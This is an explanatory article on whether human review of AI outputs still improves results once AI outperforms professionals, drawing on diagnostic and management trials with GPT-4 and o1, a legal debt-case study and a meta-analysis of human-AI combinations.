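# Whether human review still adds value once AI outperforms professionals

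## What is a human in the loop, and when does one add value?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject each output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Examples include a radiologist who signs off a computer's reading of a scan and a lawyer who corrects a machine-drafted contract before it goes to the client. Organisations use human reviewers mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. The benefit is obvious while the person is the better judge, but less obvious once the AI gets more cases right than the professional who checks it, because the reviewer can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

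AI systems now beat human benchmarks across a range of tasks, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), but most rules and professional bodies still expect a person to approve what the systems produce. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes the head of the American Medical Association as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". Some authors now say that human review does harm. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, expect it to worsen the performance of a superior AI.

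### One nodule, several arrangements

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine encounter that illustrates most of the problem. An endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound sees a nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's output, the patient may undergo care that she doesn't need and that could hurt her. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document and justify skipping a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

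Overriding an AI means replacing its output with one's own. An override can correct a mistake or create one, and an endocrinologist, for example, has to decide whether to override before she knows which it will do.

She is in the loop because nothing happens to the patient until she decides. If the tool's reading instead went straight to the booking system and scheduled the biopsy before anyone could change it, that would be AI alone. Medicine already has examples. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist re-reading the images at the point of care.

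Or the tool might book biopsies by itself while a clinician watches the bookings and cancels those that look mistaken. She is then a human on the loop, someone who watches a system act by itself and can step in. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people usually use this phrase to mean that a human could intervene but doesn't have to. In the hospital workflows described in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), staff on the loop look at flagged or sampled cases after the AI has acted. Timing matters a lot here because a clinician can still cancel a biopsy booked for next week, but bad advice that an automated phone line has already given a patient is harder to take back.

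"Hybrid" is the broad term for any arrangement in which a person and an AI both shape the final decision. It covers the endocrinologist with her veto, the clinician watching the bookings, and a doctor who consults the AI before making up her own mind. It also covers selective review, where only some cases go to a person, usually those in which the AI is least confident. Real systems often mix these. Even the system that Poursoltan and colleagues label "automated" uses AI alone only for routine work and passes cases that meet preset criteria to staff, which is a form of selective review.

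A name on a form doesn't show which arrangement a clinic has. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for human judgment to protect patients: the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. If an endocrinologist has a full waiting room and no time to assess the outputs, the arrangement is close to AI alone, even though a human signs the form.

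Wilson and colleagues blame some of the vagueness on the metaphor. Engineers drew loops for remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send readings to a controller and instructions go back, and a person can be part of that circuit. A diagnosis has no such circuit, so "in the loop" doesn't specify what the person sees, when she sees it or whether she can change anything. They call using the phrase to make a system look safe, without disclosing these details, "humanwashing". The temptation to do this is commercial as well as bureaucratic. Many vendors sell physician review of every output as the safe and responsible way to deploy AI, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

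### How a reviewer goes wrong

Even if the endocrinologist has the time and the authority, she can still fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, she might see "highly suspicious" on the screen, drop her own reading and order the biopsy without looking at the image again. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes this bias as clinicians delegating their cognitive authority to the system, and warns that the danger grows when time is short and decisions are complex.

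A reviewer can also fail by accepting too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or overrule an algorithm despite knowing it is more accurate. Distrusting an unproven tool is prudent and doesn't count. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that people often reject advice from an algorithm they know outperforms them, even when doing so leaves them worse off. People also excuse a mistake more readily when a human made it. The aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, which is a problem for professional review because it relies on giving experts the veto.

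Both tendencies can occur in the same doctor, who may accept a wrong flag and then overrule a correct one an hour later. Telling her to be more sceptical in general may reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, so she needs to be able to tell correct flags from wrong ones.

A hospital can't measure that ability from its logs either. As Poursoltan and colleagues point out, close agreement between an AI's risk scores and clinicians' actions may reflect appropriate reliance or over-reliance, and a lightly edited draft may have been accurate or may have been read carelessly. Override counts are ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether a reviewer helped, someone has to establish the right answer independently of both the reviewer and the AI, at least for the cases where they disagreed.

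Whether the human or the AI is more accurate also depends on the cases being judged. Under distribution shift, the cases a system handles in use differ from those on which its developers built or tested it. A thyroid tool developed on one hospital's patients may be used elsewhere on an older population, or on images from a different make of scanner, and its tested accuracy may not carry over. Sánchez lists sensitivity to such shifts as a characteristic weakness of computational systems. Hospitals track performance over time to detect the problem, but a fall in measured performance can be misleading. If an alert prompts staff to prevent the event it predicted, the prediction will look wrong afterwards, and Poursoltan and colleagues warn against mistaking that effect for a decline in the model.

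### Better than whom?

Public argument about human review often goes wrong over what to compare it with. In an invented example, an endocrinologist working alone classifies 80 of 100 nodules correctly, the AI alone classifies 92 correctly, and the endocrinologist reviewing the AI's output classifies 87 correctly. The hybrid does better than the endocrinologist alone but worse than the AI alone, so whether it worked depends on which of the two is the baseline.

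Human review adds value if the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone. If doctors give 80 correct answers unaided and 87 with AI, the AI has helped the doctors, but this comparison doesn't show whether their review improved on the AI's answers. If the AI alone gives 92 correct answers, having a doctor review its output lowers the total by five.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) supplies the standard terms. "Human augmentation" means that a human and an AI together outperform the human alone. "Human-AI synergy", also called complementarity, means that they outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. The test for synergy is therefore whether the combination beats whichever of the two performs better alone. Once that is the AI rather than the professional, a combination can outperform the unaided professional and still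 be less accurate than the AI, so augmentation no longer shows that human review improves accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that augmentation can be an important measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A clinic that isn't allowed to let the AI act alone has good reason to ask whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. Even so, the clinic and whoever wrote the rule would need a comparison with the AI alone to learn how much the rule reduces accuracy.

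The confusion persists partly because people assume that two heads are better than one. Medical informatics has a "fundamental theorem", which *Why are humans still in the loop* states as the claim that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. This is a conjecture about how people and machines combine, and experiments can contradict it. If it were a proven theorem, nobody would need to choose a yardstick, since the pair would beat both the human alone and the computer alone.

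Study design is also to blame. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone gathered a large body of experiments on people working with generative AI, and only a small minority of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that a tool helps its users, but not that the users add anything to what the tool would achieve by itself. Hospitals can get the measurement through what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the AI runs in the background on current patients, staff see none of its outputs, and evaluators later compare the logged answers with what happened. This measures the AI's own accuracy at that hospital, but not what will happen once clinicians start acting on its outputs, so the hospital has to measure the hybrid of clinician and AI separately.

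The weaker party can still help. In the invented example, the AI gets 8 of the 100 nodules wrong. A reviewer who gets only 80 right by herself would produce a perfect score if she recognised those 8 errors and left the other 92 answers alone. She might know that the tool misreads scar tissue from earlier surgery, and step in only there. So an AI's higher average accuracy doesn't settle whether a hybrid can beat it, but it does mean that the reviewer has few errors to fix and many right answers to leave alone.

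### Three senses of "adds value"

So far "value" has meant accuracy, the share of cases that end up right. If researchers have reliable answers to score against, they can directly test whether review raises accuracy above what the AI achieves alone. But accuracy counts every error equally, even though in the thyroid case a missed cancer can do far more damage than a false alarm, which leads to a needless biopsy.

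Review can reduce accuracy and still lower expected harm, which weighs each possible error by how likely it is and how much damage it does. Suppose the AI's 8 errors are 4 missed cancers and 4 false alarms, and the 13 errors left after review are 1 missed cancer and 12 false alarms. Accuracy has fallen from 92 to 87 percent, but review has prevented three missed cancers while adding eight false alarms. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is at least three times as bad as a needless biopsy. Review can just as easily increase expected harm if doctors dismiss correct alarms.

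However, many tools score suspicion on a scale, and an operator can often make a similar trade without a reviewer by lowering the score at which the tool raises an alarm. A fair test therefore compares the reviewer with an AI tuned to the same degree of caution, since beating the default setting is weaker evidence that the reviewer adds value. The harm calculation should also include the time and attention that review takes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues stress that clinicians already care for patients at the limits of both, and time spent checking an AI is not available for other patients.

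People who defend oversight as a safeguard often aim to prevent harm rather than improve accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's aim for human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary cases could still serve that aim by preventing a rare disaster, but whether reviewers do so is an empirical question.

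Human review may also serve a purpose other than accuracy, one that would remain even if AI never erred. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman hold that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot assume the responsibilities of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome. No accuracy trial could refute this argument, since it doesn't rest on doctors being more accurate. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter still concedes that doctors may sometimes get in the way of an AI's diagnosis and management decisions, but maintains that they bring many other things to the encounter and that patients will continue to value them.

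Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, which is poor accountability if the doctor had no realistic chance of catching the error. It is also unclear how many of the purposes claimed for review require a veto over each output. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, comfort the patient and help her choose a treatment without the power to change the AI's conclusion. A named person could answer for how well the tool performs across a whole clinic without approving each scan. Anyone who defends review on these grounds has to show that the purpose needs a person in the loop and is worth any accuracy lost through review.

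## How does AI alone compare with professionals who use it?

Several medical trials and at least one legal experiment have compared professionals alone, professionals with an AI, and the AI alone on the same cases. In the medical trials, the AI alone scored as well as the doctors who used it, or better. In the legal experiment, law students who used an AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone, though the difference was small enough to be chance. However, most of these experiments didn't test the arrangement that hospitals and regulators mean when they ask for a human in the loop.

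### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 American doctors, recruited in late 2023, had an hour to diagnose up to six cases from written summaries of real patients' histories, examination findings and test results. About half were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and the rest were residents, who were still training. A randomly chosen half of the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, through ChatGPT, and all of them could use ordinary references such as Google and the medical site UpToDate. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

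Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. Its adjusted lead over doctors without it was 16 points, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because there were so few cases.

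These figures are marks for a written answer, not the share of diagnoses that were correct. Each doctor filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know whose answers they were reading gave most of the marks for the possible diagnoses and the findings. A doctor who recognised the disease at once and wrote little could therefore score lower than a model that wrote everything down. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, suggested in Lifespan Research Institute's *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* that once doctors feel confident, they don't spend time or space explaining themselves.

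Access to such a high-scoring model helped the doctors little, even though all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it. According to Lifespan Research Institute, many treated it like a search engine, asking short questions instead of giving it the whole case, and doctors often dismissed valid suggestions. These explanations are plausible, but as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't test any of them.

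The result also doesn't directly measure the effect of human review, because the doctors weren't checking the answers that earned GPT-4 its 92 percent. They were consulting a chatbot however they liked, and some may never have seen the answer that the researchers' prompt produced. A doctor who never gets the good answer from the model loses the same marks as one who reads it and rejects it, but only the second has overruled the AI. So the 16-point gap between 92 and 76 percent can't all be attributed to human review, since some unknown part of it comes from doctors not knowing how to prompt the model.

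### Putting the AI's answer in front of the doctor

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that obstacle in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 doctors the same six vignettes and the same grid, but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a customised GPT-4 that had the prompting instructions built in, so doctors only had to paste in the case. The AI and the doctor each worked up a diagnosis. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and briefly critiqued each candidate diagnosis.

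The researchers randomly assigned 27 of the doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other 43 to answer first, then read the AI's analysis and decide whether to revise. The average score was 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the doctor did, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75 percent. Everett and colleagues give the score for AI alone as 90 percent in their abstract and 87 percent in their results. Both figures are higher than the other three scores, but the AI's lead over the doctors who used it wasn't statistically significant.

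This is weaker evidence of a tie than it may seem, because the AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers and the trial was sized to detect a ten-point difference between the two workflows. It could have missed a true gap of four or five points between the AI and the doctors using it. Still, the trial found no sign of complementarity, and its results make it hard to believe that the doctors added much to the AI's score.

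The 75 percent baseline is the score of the second-opinion doctors' own first answers, before they read anything from the AI, not the score of a third group of doctors. Their seven-point gain is therefore the difference between their first and revised answers, and some of it might have come from simply looking again.

The final diagnosis and next steps, which carry 4 of the 19 available points, are the part of the scoring grid that would directly affect a patient. After reading the AI's opinion, doctors improved their score on those points in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. These results measure the AI's effect on the doctors' answers, so they don't show whether doctors would improve the AI's.

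Everett and colleagues also found that doctors influenced the AI. In the second-opinion version, doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from each version, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of second-opinion cases, but in only 3 percent of cases where the AI went first. Two opinions are most useful when they go wrong on different cases, and an AI that drifts towards the doctor's view will repeat some of the doctor's mistakes. Letting the doctor answer first protects her independence, but the AI may lose its own if it sees her answer. A hospital could presumably avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it sees the doctor's.

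Assisted doctors' scores rose from 76 percent in the 2023 trial to between 82 and 85 percent in the later one, while GPT-4's own score hardly changed. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the workflow. They may be right, but doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and the later group had more practice with generative AI. Nearly two in five of them used it every week, compared with 16 percent of the earlier group. The two trials also used different graders.

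### When there is no single right answer

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial on which Goh was again first author, tested management reasoning, or deciding what to do next for a patient. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but these decisions often have no single right answer. In an example from the trial, a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, and repeat scans may be best if the patient doesn't have long to live.

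In a randomized trial of 92 doctors, 46 used GPT-4 along with conventional resources and 46 used conventional resources only. All answered questions about five vignettes based on real patients, with information arriving in stages, as it would on a ward. Experts wrote the marking schemes. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 percent and doctors without it 35.7 percent, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 percent.

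Doctors who used the model did about as well here as the model alone, with an uncertainty of about eight points either way. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had a smaller lead over unaided doctors. It was about 7 points ahead here, a difference that was not statistically significant, compared with 16 points on the diagnostic vignettes.

GPT-4 helped the doctors, but they spent an average of more than 13 minutes on each case to reach the score that GPT-4 reached without them. If the marking scheme captured everything that matters, a clinic that was free to use the AI alone would gain nothing from the doctors' time.

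The score probably didn't capture everything a reviewer contributes. A reviewer's main job is to remove bad recommendations, but graders gave no penalty for wrong answers, so removing one earned no credit. Longer answers also tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. In a separate assessment of harm, graders rated 7.7 percent of answers from doctors with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent from doctors without it as potentially causing severe harm. The small difference is some reassurance about giving doctors the tool.

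### A newer model against older scores

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest gap in this literature. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and since superseded, had a median score of 89 percent on the same five management vignettes, while doctors with GPT-4 had a median of 41 percent. The adjusted gap was 41.9 points.

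Almost all of the 41.9-point gap between o1-preview and the doctors is a difference between two AI models. The doctors' scores came from the earlier management trial, in which they had GPT-4 rather than o1-preview, and GPT-4 by itself scored 41.0 points below o1-preview on the same cases. The gap therefore doesn't show that doctors throw away half of what an AI offers. How well they would have done with o1-preview is unknown. They might have matched its 89 percent, or scored lower or higher. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the model, whereas the original experiments included people working with an AI, and they call for studies of the two together.

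They also gave o1-preview the six diagnostic vignettes that the other trials had used. It scored 97 percent, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4 alone and 76 percent for doctors using GPT-4. o1-preview gave only one answer to each of the six cases, so the interval around its lead over those doctors was wide, from 2 points behind to 39 points ahead.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The published version drops "superhuman" from its title and acknowledges that o1-preview didn't always improve robustly on earlier models. One exception concerns "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview earned full marks for documenting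 its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians, but it wasn't significantly better than the physicians at including the cannot-miss diagnoses. For readers who care more about harm than average scores, the result on cannot-miss diagnoses probably matters more than the one on documentation.

One experiment in the *Science* paper used real patients' records, so it is harder to dismiss as an exam. Brodeur and colleagues took the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston as they stood at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two attending physicians and the model o1, the full successor to o1-preview, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told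 whether a physician or the model had written each one, and they could rarely tell.

At triage, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 of 76 patients (67.1 percent), compared with 42 (55.3 percent) and 38 (50.0 percent) for the two physicians. All three improved as more information came in. By admission, the counts were 62 for o1 and 60 and 53 for the physicians, so o1's lead over the better physician had fallen from nine patients to two.

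This experiment compared AI alone with doctors alone. None of the doctors saw o1's list, so the results can't show whether reviewing it would have helped or hurt. At triage, o1 missed 25 patients' diagnoses. A reviewer would have had something to contribute if the physicians got many of those 25 right, but very little if they missed the same patients, and the totals don't show which happened.

The task was also narrower than some of the publicity implied. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release saying that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The doctors and the model had listed diagnoses for a second opinion. They hadn't made decisions in real time or managed anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of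 concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide who needs attention first and where to send each patient, which they can do before anyone knows the diagnosis.

### Checking debt cases in court

A test in legal work is closer to ordinary review. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Before granting it, the court is supposed to check that the paperwork meets the law. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, and the files average about 55 pages.

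Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this job using GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within the four-year time limit and whether the documents prove who owns the debt. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages it relied on so the reader can check them in the original file.

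The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then had them review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned some students to work with the assistant's recommendations and others without. They counted the majority view of three trained annotators as the right answer. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time.

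Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students in the study were right about 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone just under 93 percent, and students using the assistant just under 94 percent. Students using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The exception was whether the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, where the assistant alone was right in 93 percent of reviews and students using it in 91 percent. One would expect this pattern from complementarity, but Worledge and colleagues say the advantage over the assistant alone wasn't statistically significant.

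If the advantage is real, a few differences might explain why it appears here and not in the medical trials. The students ruled on the AI's recommendations one by one, with the evidence beside them, which is closer to being a human in the loop than anything the doctors did with a chatbot. They also started only about 4 points behind the AI. Finally, their questions were easier to check. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. The date of a last payment is easy to verify once someone points to the line that states it, but no line in a medical vignette states the diagnosis.

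However, accuracy is a poor guide to how much this review achieved, because most of the cases met most of the requirements. On two of the seven requirements there were no defective cases, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have scored 100 percent and beaten the students, the assistant and the two combined. A court needs reviewers to find the defects. Among the 204 reviews in each group, 11 involved a defect serious enough to block the judgment. Unaided students rejected 8 of those and students with the assistant rejected 9. The assistant made a clear difference in another 18 reviews, where a creditor claimed too much. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and unaided students caught 11. Worledge and colleagues don't give these counts for the assistant alone, so the one-point lead in average accuracy that students with the assistant had over the assistant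 alone doesn't show whether they caught serious defects that the AI would have missed.

The students were also a demanding benchmark because they rejected far more requests than the court does. In a random sample of about 90 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although the researchers found 6 with defects that should have blocked the judgment. Court staff had reviewed those cases, and the people sued still lost. An AI that fell well short of the students with the assistant could still do better than an overworked attorney who spends four minutes on a review.

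Earlier legal experiments mostly tested how AI help affects people's work, rather than how AI alone compares with professionals who use it. Worledge and colleagues describe one in which 59 law students worked on drafting assignments with GPT-4, and another in which 206 read legal complaints with the help of AI summaries or highlighting. The main finding in both was that some kinds of AI help saved time without much change in quality. These results don't show much about whether a law firm should still have a lawyer review the tool's work before it reaches the client.

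### What the experiments have in common

The table shows the four three-way comparisons. Their scoring differs, so figures can be compared within a row but not down a column.

| Study | Different cases | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 6 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | the same 6 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
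| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 5 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Worledge and colleagues, debt cases | 168 | 88% | 94% | 93% |

The most worrying column in the table is the number of cases. The three medical trials used eleven written cases between them, and Brodeur and colleagues reused the same eleven to compare o1-preview with doctors who had used GPT-4. Hundreds of doctors' answers can give a good estimate of how doctors do on those cases, but they can't show how the comparison would look on others. The six diagnostic vignettes were also chosen to exclude simple and exceedingly rare cases. That is sensible for an exam, but the value of a human check might differ most on routine and very rare cases.

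In all four studies, people had already chosen the information in each case file. The professionals and the AI started from the same facts, and neither had to take a patient's history or notice that a document was missing from the court's system. This probably makes the AI look better than it would in practice, and Goh and colleagues give it as one reason why their result doesn't justify using GPT-4 for diagnosis without a doctor.

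Most participants in these studies had little experience with the AI tools. In the 2023 trial, 29 of the 50 doctors had never used a large language model or used one less than once a month. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than doctors without it among the more frequent users, but there was no difference among the less experienced. These groups were too small for this to be strong evidence, but it fits the idea that inexperience explains some of the 2023 gap. The law students were new to both the assistant and debt cases, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds of such cases.

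More practice could also make results worse. After a year of using an assistant, someone may know which of its recommendations to distrust, or may have stopped opening the citations. Sessions of one to four hours are too short to show which happens, and the answer could change the order of the last two columns in the table. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

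## Does it follow that human review makes a better AI worse?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay that uses results like these to make a general case against human review. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an online clinic.

1. AI alone already matches or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. It is still improving.
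2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together.
3. Therefore, as AI improves, physicians who oversee it at these tasks will probably make patients' care worse.

The authors write that "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), and they apply this to humans on the loop too. Owens reports that they expect superior autonomous AI to be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

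The conclusion follows if both premises are true and the tests behind them measure what matters to patients. Premise 1 compares physicians alone with AI alone, so by itself it implies nothing about review. The case against oversight therefore depends on premise 2.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that language models remain unpredictable under some adversarial tests, and that a few studies since 2024 still found physicians matching or beating AI. They also exempt radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians there, according to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026). So even on the authors' view, a hospital has to establish premise 1 separately for each task before it removes human reviewers.

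Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interest isn't simple, though, because Vinod Khosla's *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* describes his son's start-up as one where doctors supervise AI assistants, the kind of care that the *JAMA* essay expects AI alone to surpass. The oncologist Vinay Prasad dismisses the complaint about conflicts of interest because, he says, most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. His argument is hardly reassuring, but the main evidence for premise 2 comes from researchers outside the group.

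### What the 106 experiments found

That evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, which is close to what hospitals mean by a human in the loop.

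The experiments scored performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, M₂ is the average score of the comparison group, and s is the standard deviation of scores, pooled across the two groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. If the AI alone averages 80 points, people using it average 75, and s is 10, then g is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium effect.

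The same five-point loss gives a g of −0.25 if scores are twice as spread out, so policymakers can't convert g into a number of extra misdiagnoses without knowing the spread.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
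| The better of the two, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The fourth row is the one that supports premise 2. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

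The overall loss of 0.23 is fairly robust, staying between 0.19 and 0.28 whichever single result, experiment or paper Vaccaro and colleagues left out. They found no sign that journals had favoured studies showing losses, and any bias journals do have probably favours studies showing successful teamwork.

### Why adding a weaker judge costs accuracy

Some of this pattern would appear with any two judges of unequal skill. Suppose an AI gets 92 percent of cases right and a doctor gets 80 percent. If the final answer is the AI's in 70 percent of cases and the doctor's in the rest, and the choice is unrelated to which of them is right, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 80, or 88.4 percent. Any such mix has an expected accuracy between the two, so it is worse than using the better judge alone. A senior doctor would lose accuracy in the same way if she let a weaker colleague decide 30 percent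 of her cases, chosen at random.

The pooled figures look a lot like such a blend. Where the AI was stronger, people using it scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone, a little over halfway from the human score to the AI's. This estimate is rough because the two figures don't share a standard deviation. The baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the pair. If the human and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment probably had some luck, and the pair has to beat that score. This matters much less when the AI is far ahead.

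However, blending can't be the whole explanation. A blind mixture would also do worse than the human alone where the human was stronger, but in those experiments the combination beat both the human and the AI by 0.46, so people must have relied on the AI at roughly the right moments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

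They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the tasks differed in other ways besides how good people were at them.

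It also points to a weakness in premise 2. People judging hotel reviews were barely more accurate than chance, so they had little basis for telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A physician who gets 80 percent of cases right is in a better position, even if the AI gets 92 percent right. Overall accuracy is only a rough proxy for the ability that matters, which is recognising the AI's errors.

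A weaker reviewer doesn't have to lower the score either. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone advised by a more accurate AI can improve on her own performance by always following its advice. Her accuracy would then match that of the AI alone. But a reviewer who accepts everything adds no accuracy, and the article raises the question of why such a person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

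### From an average to a prediction

The data support premise 2 as a claim about what usually happens, but not about what always happens. The evidence is an average over experiments whose results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of the variation in their results on synergy reflects something other than sampling error. The interval of −0.71 to −0.37 is for the average loss where AI was stronger, so the result in any one experiment or hospital may well fall outside it.

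The kind of task seems to matter too. Losses came in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. These tasks supplied about 85 percent of the results. Creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, showed a gain. There were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference in results between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In medicine, calling a nodule benign or suspicious is a decision, while interviewing a patient or writing a management plan is closer to creation, so the evidence for premise 2 fits some of the five tasks better than others.

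Open-ended work may not protect the value of review, though. *AutoAnalysis*, a newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but did about as well as them on creation tasks. The advantage of creation tasks may therefore be another effect of relative skill, and it could shrink as AI gets better at open-ended work.

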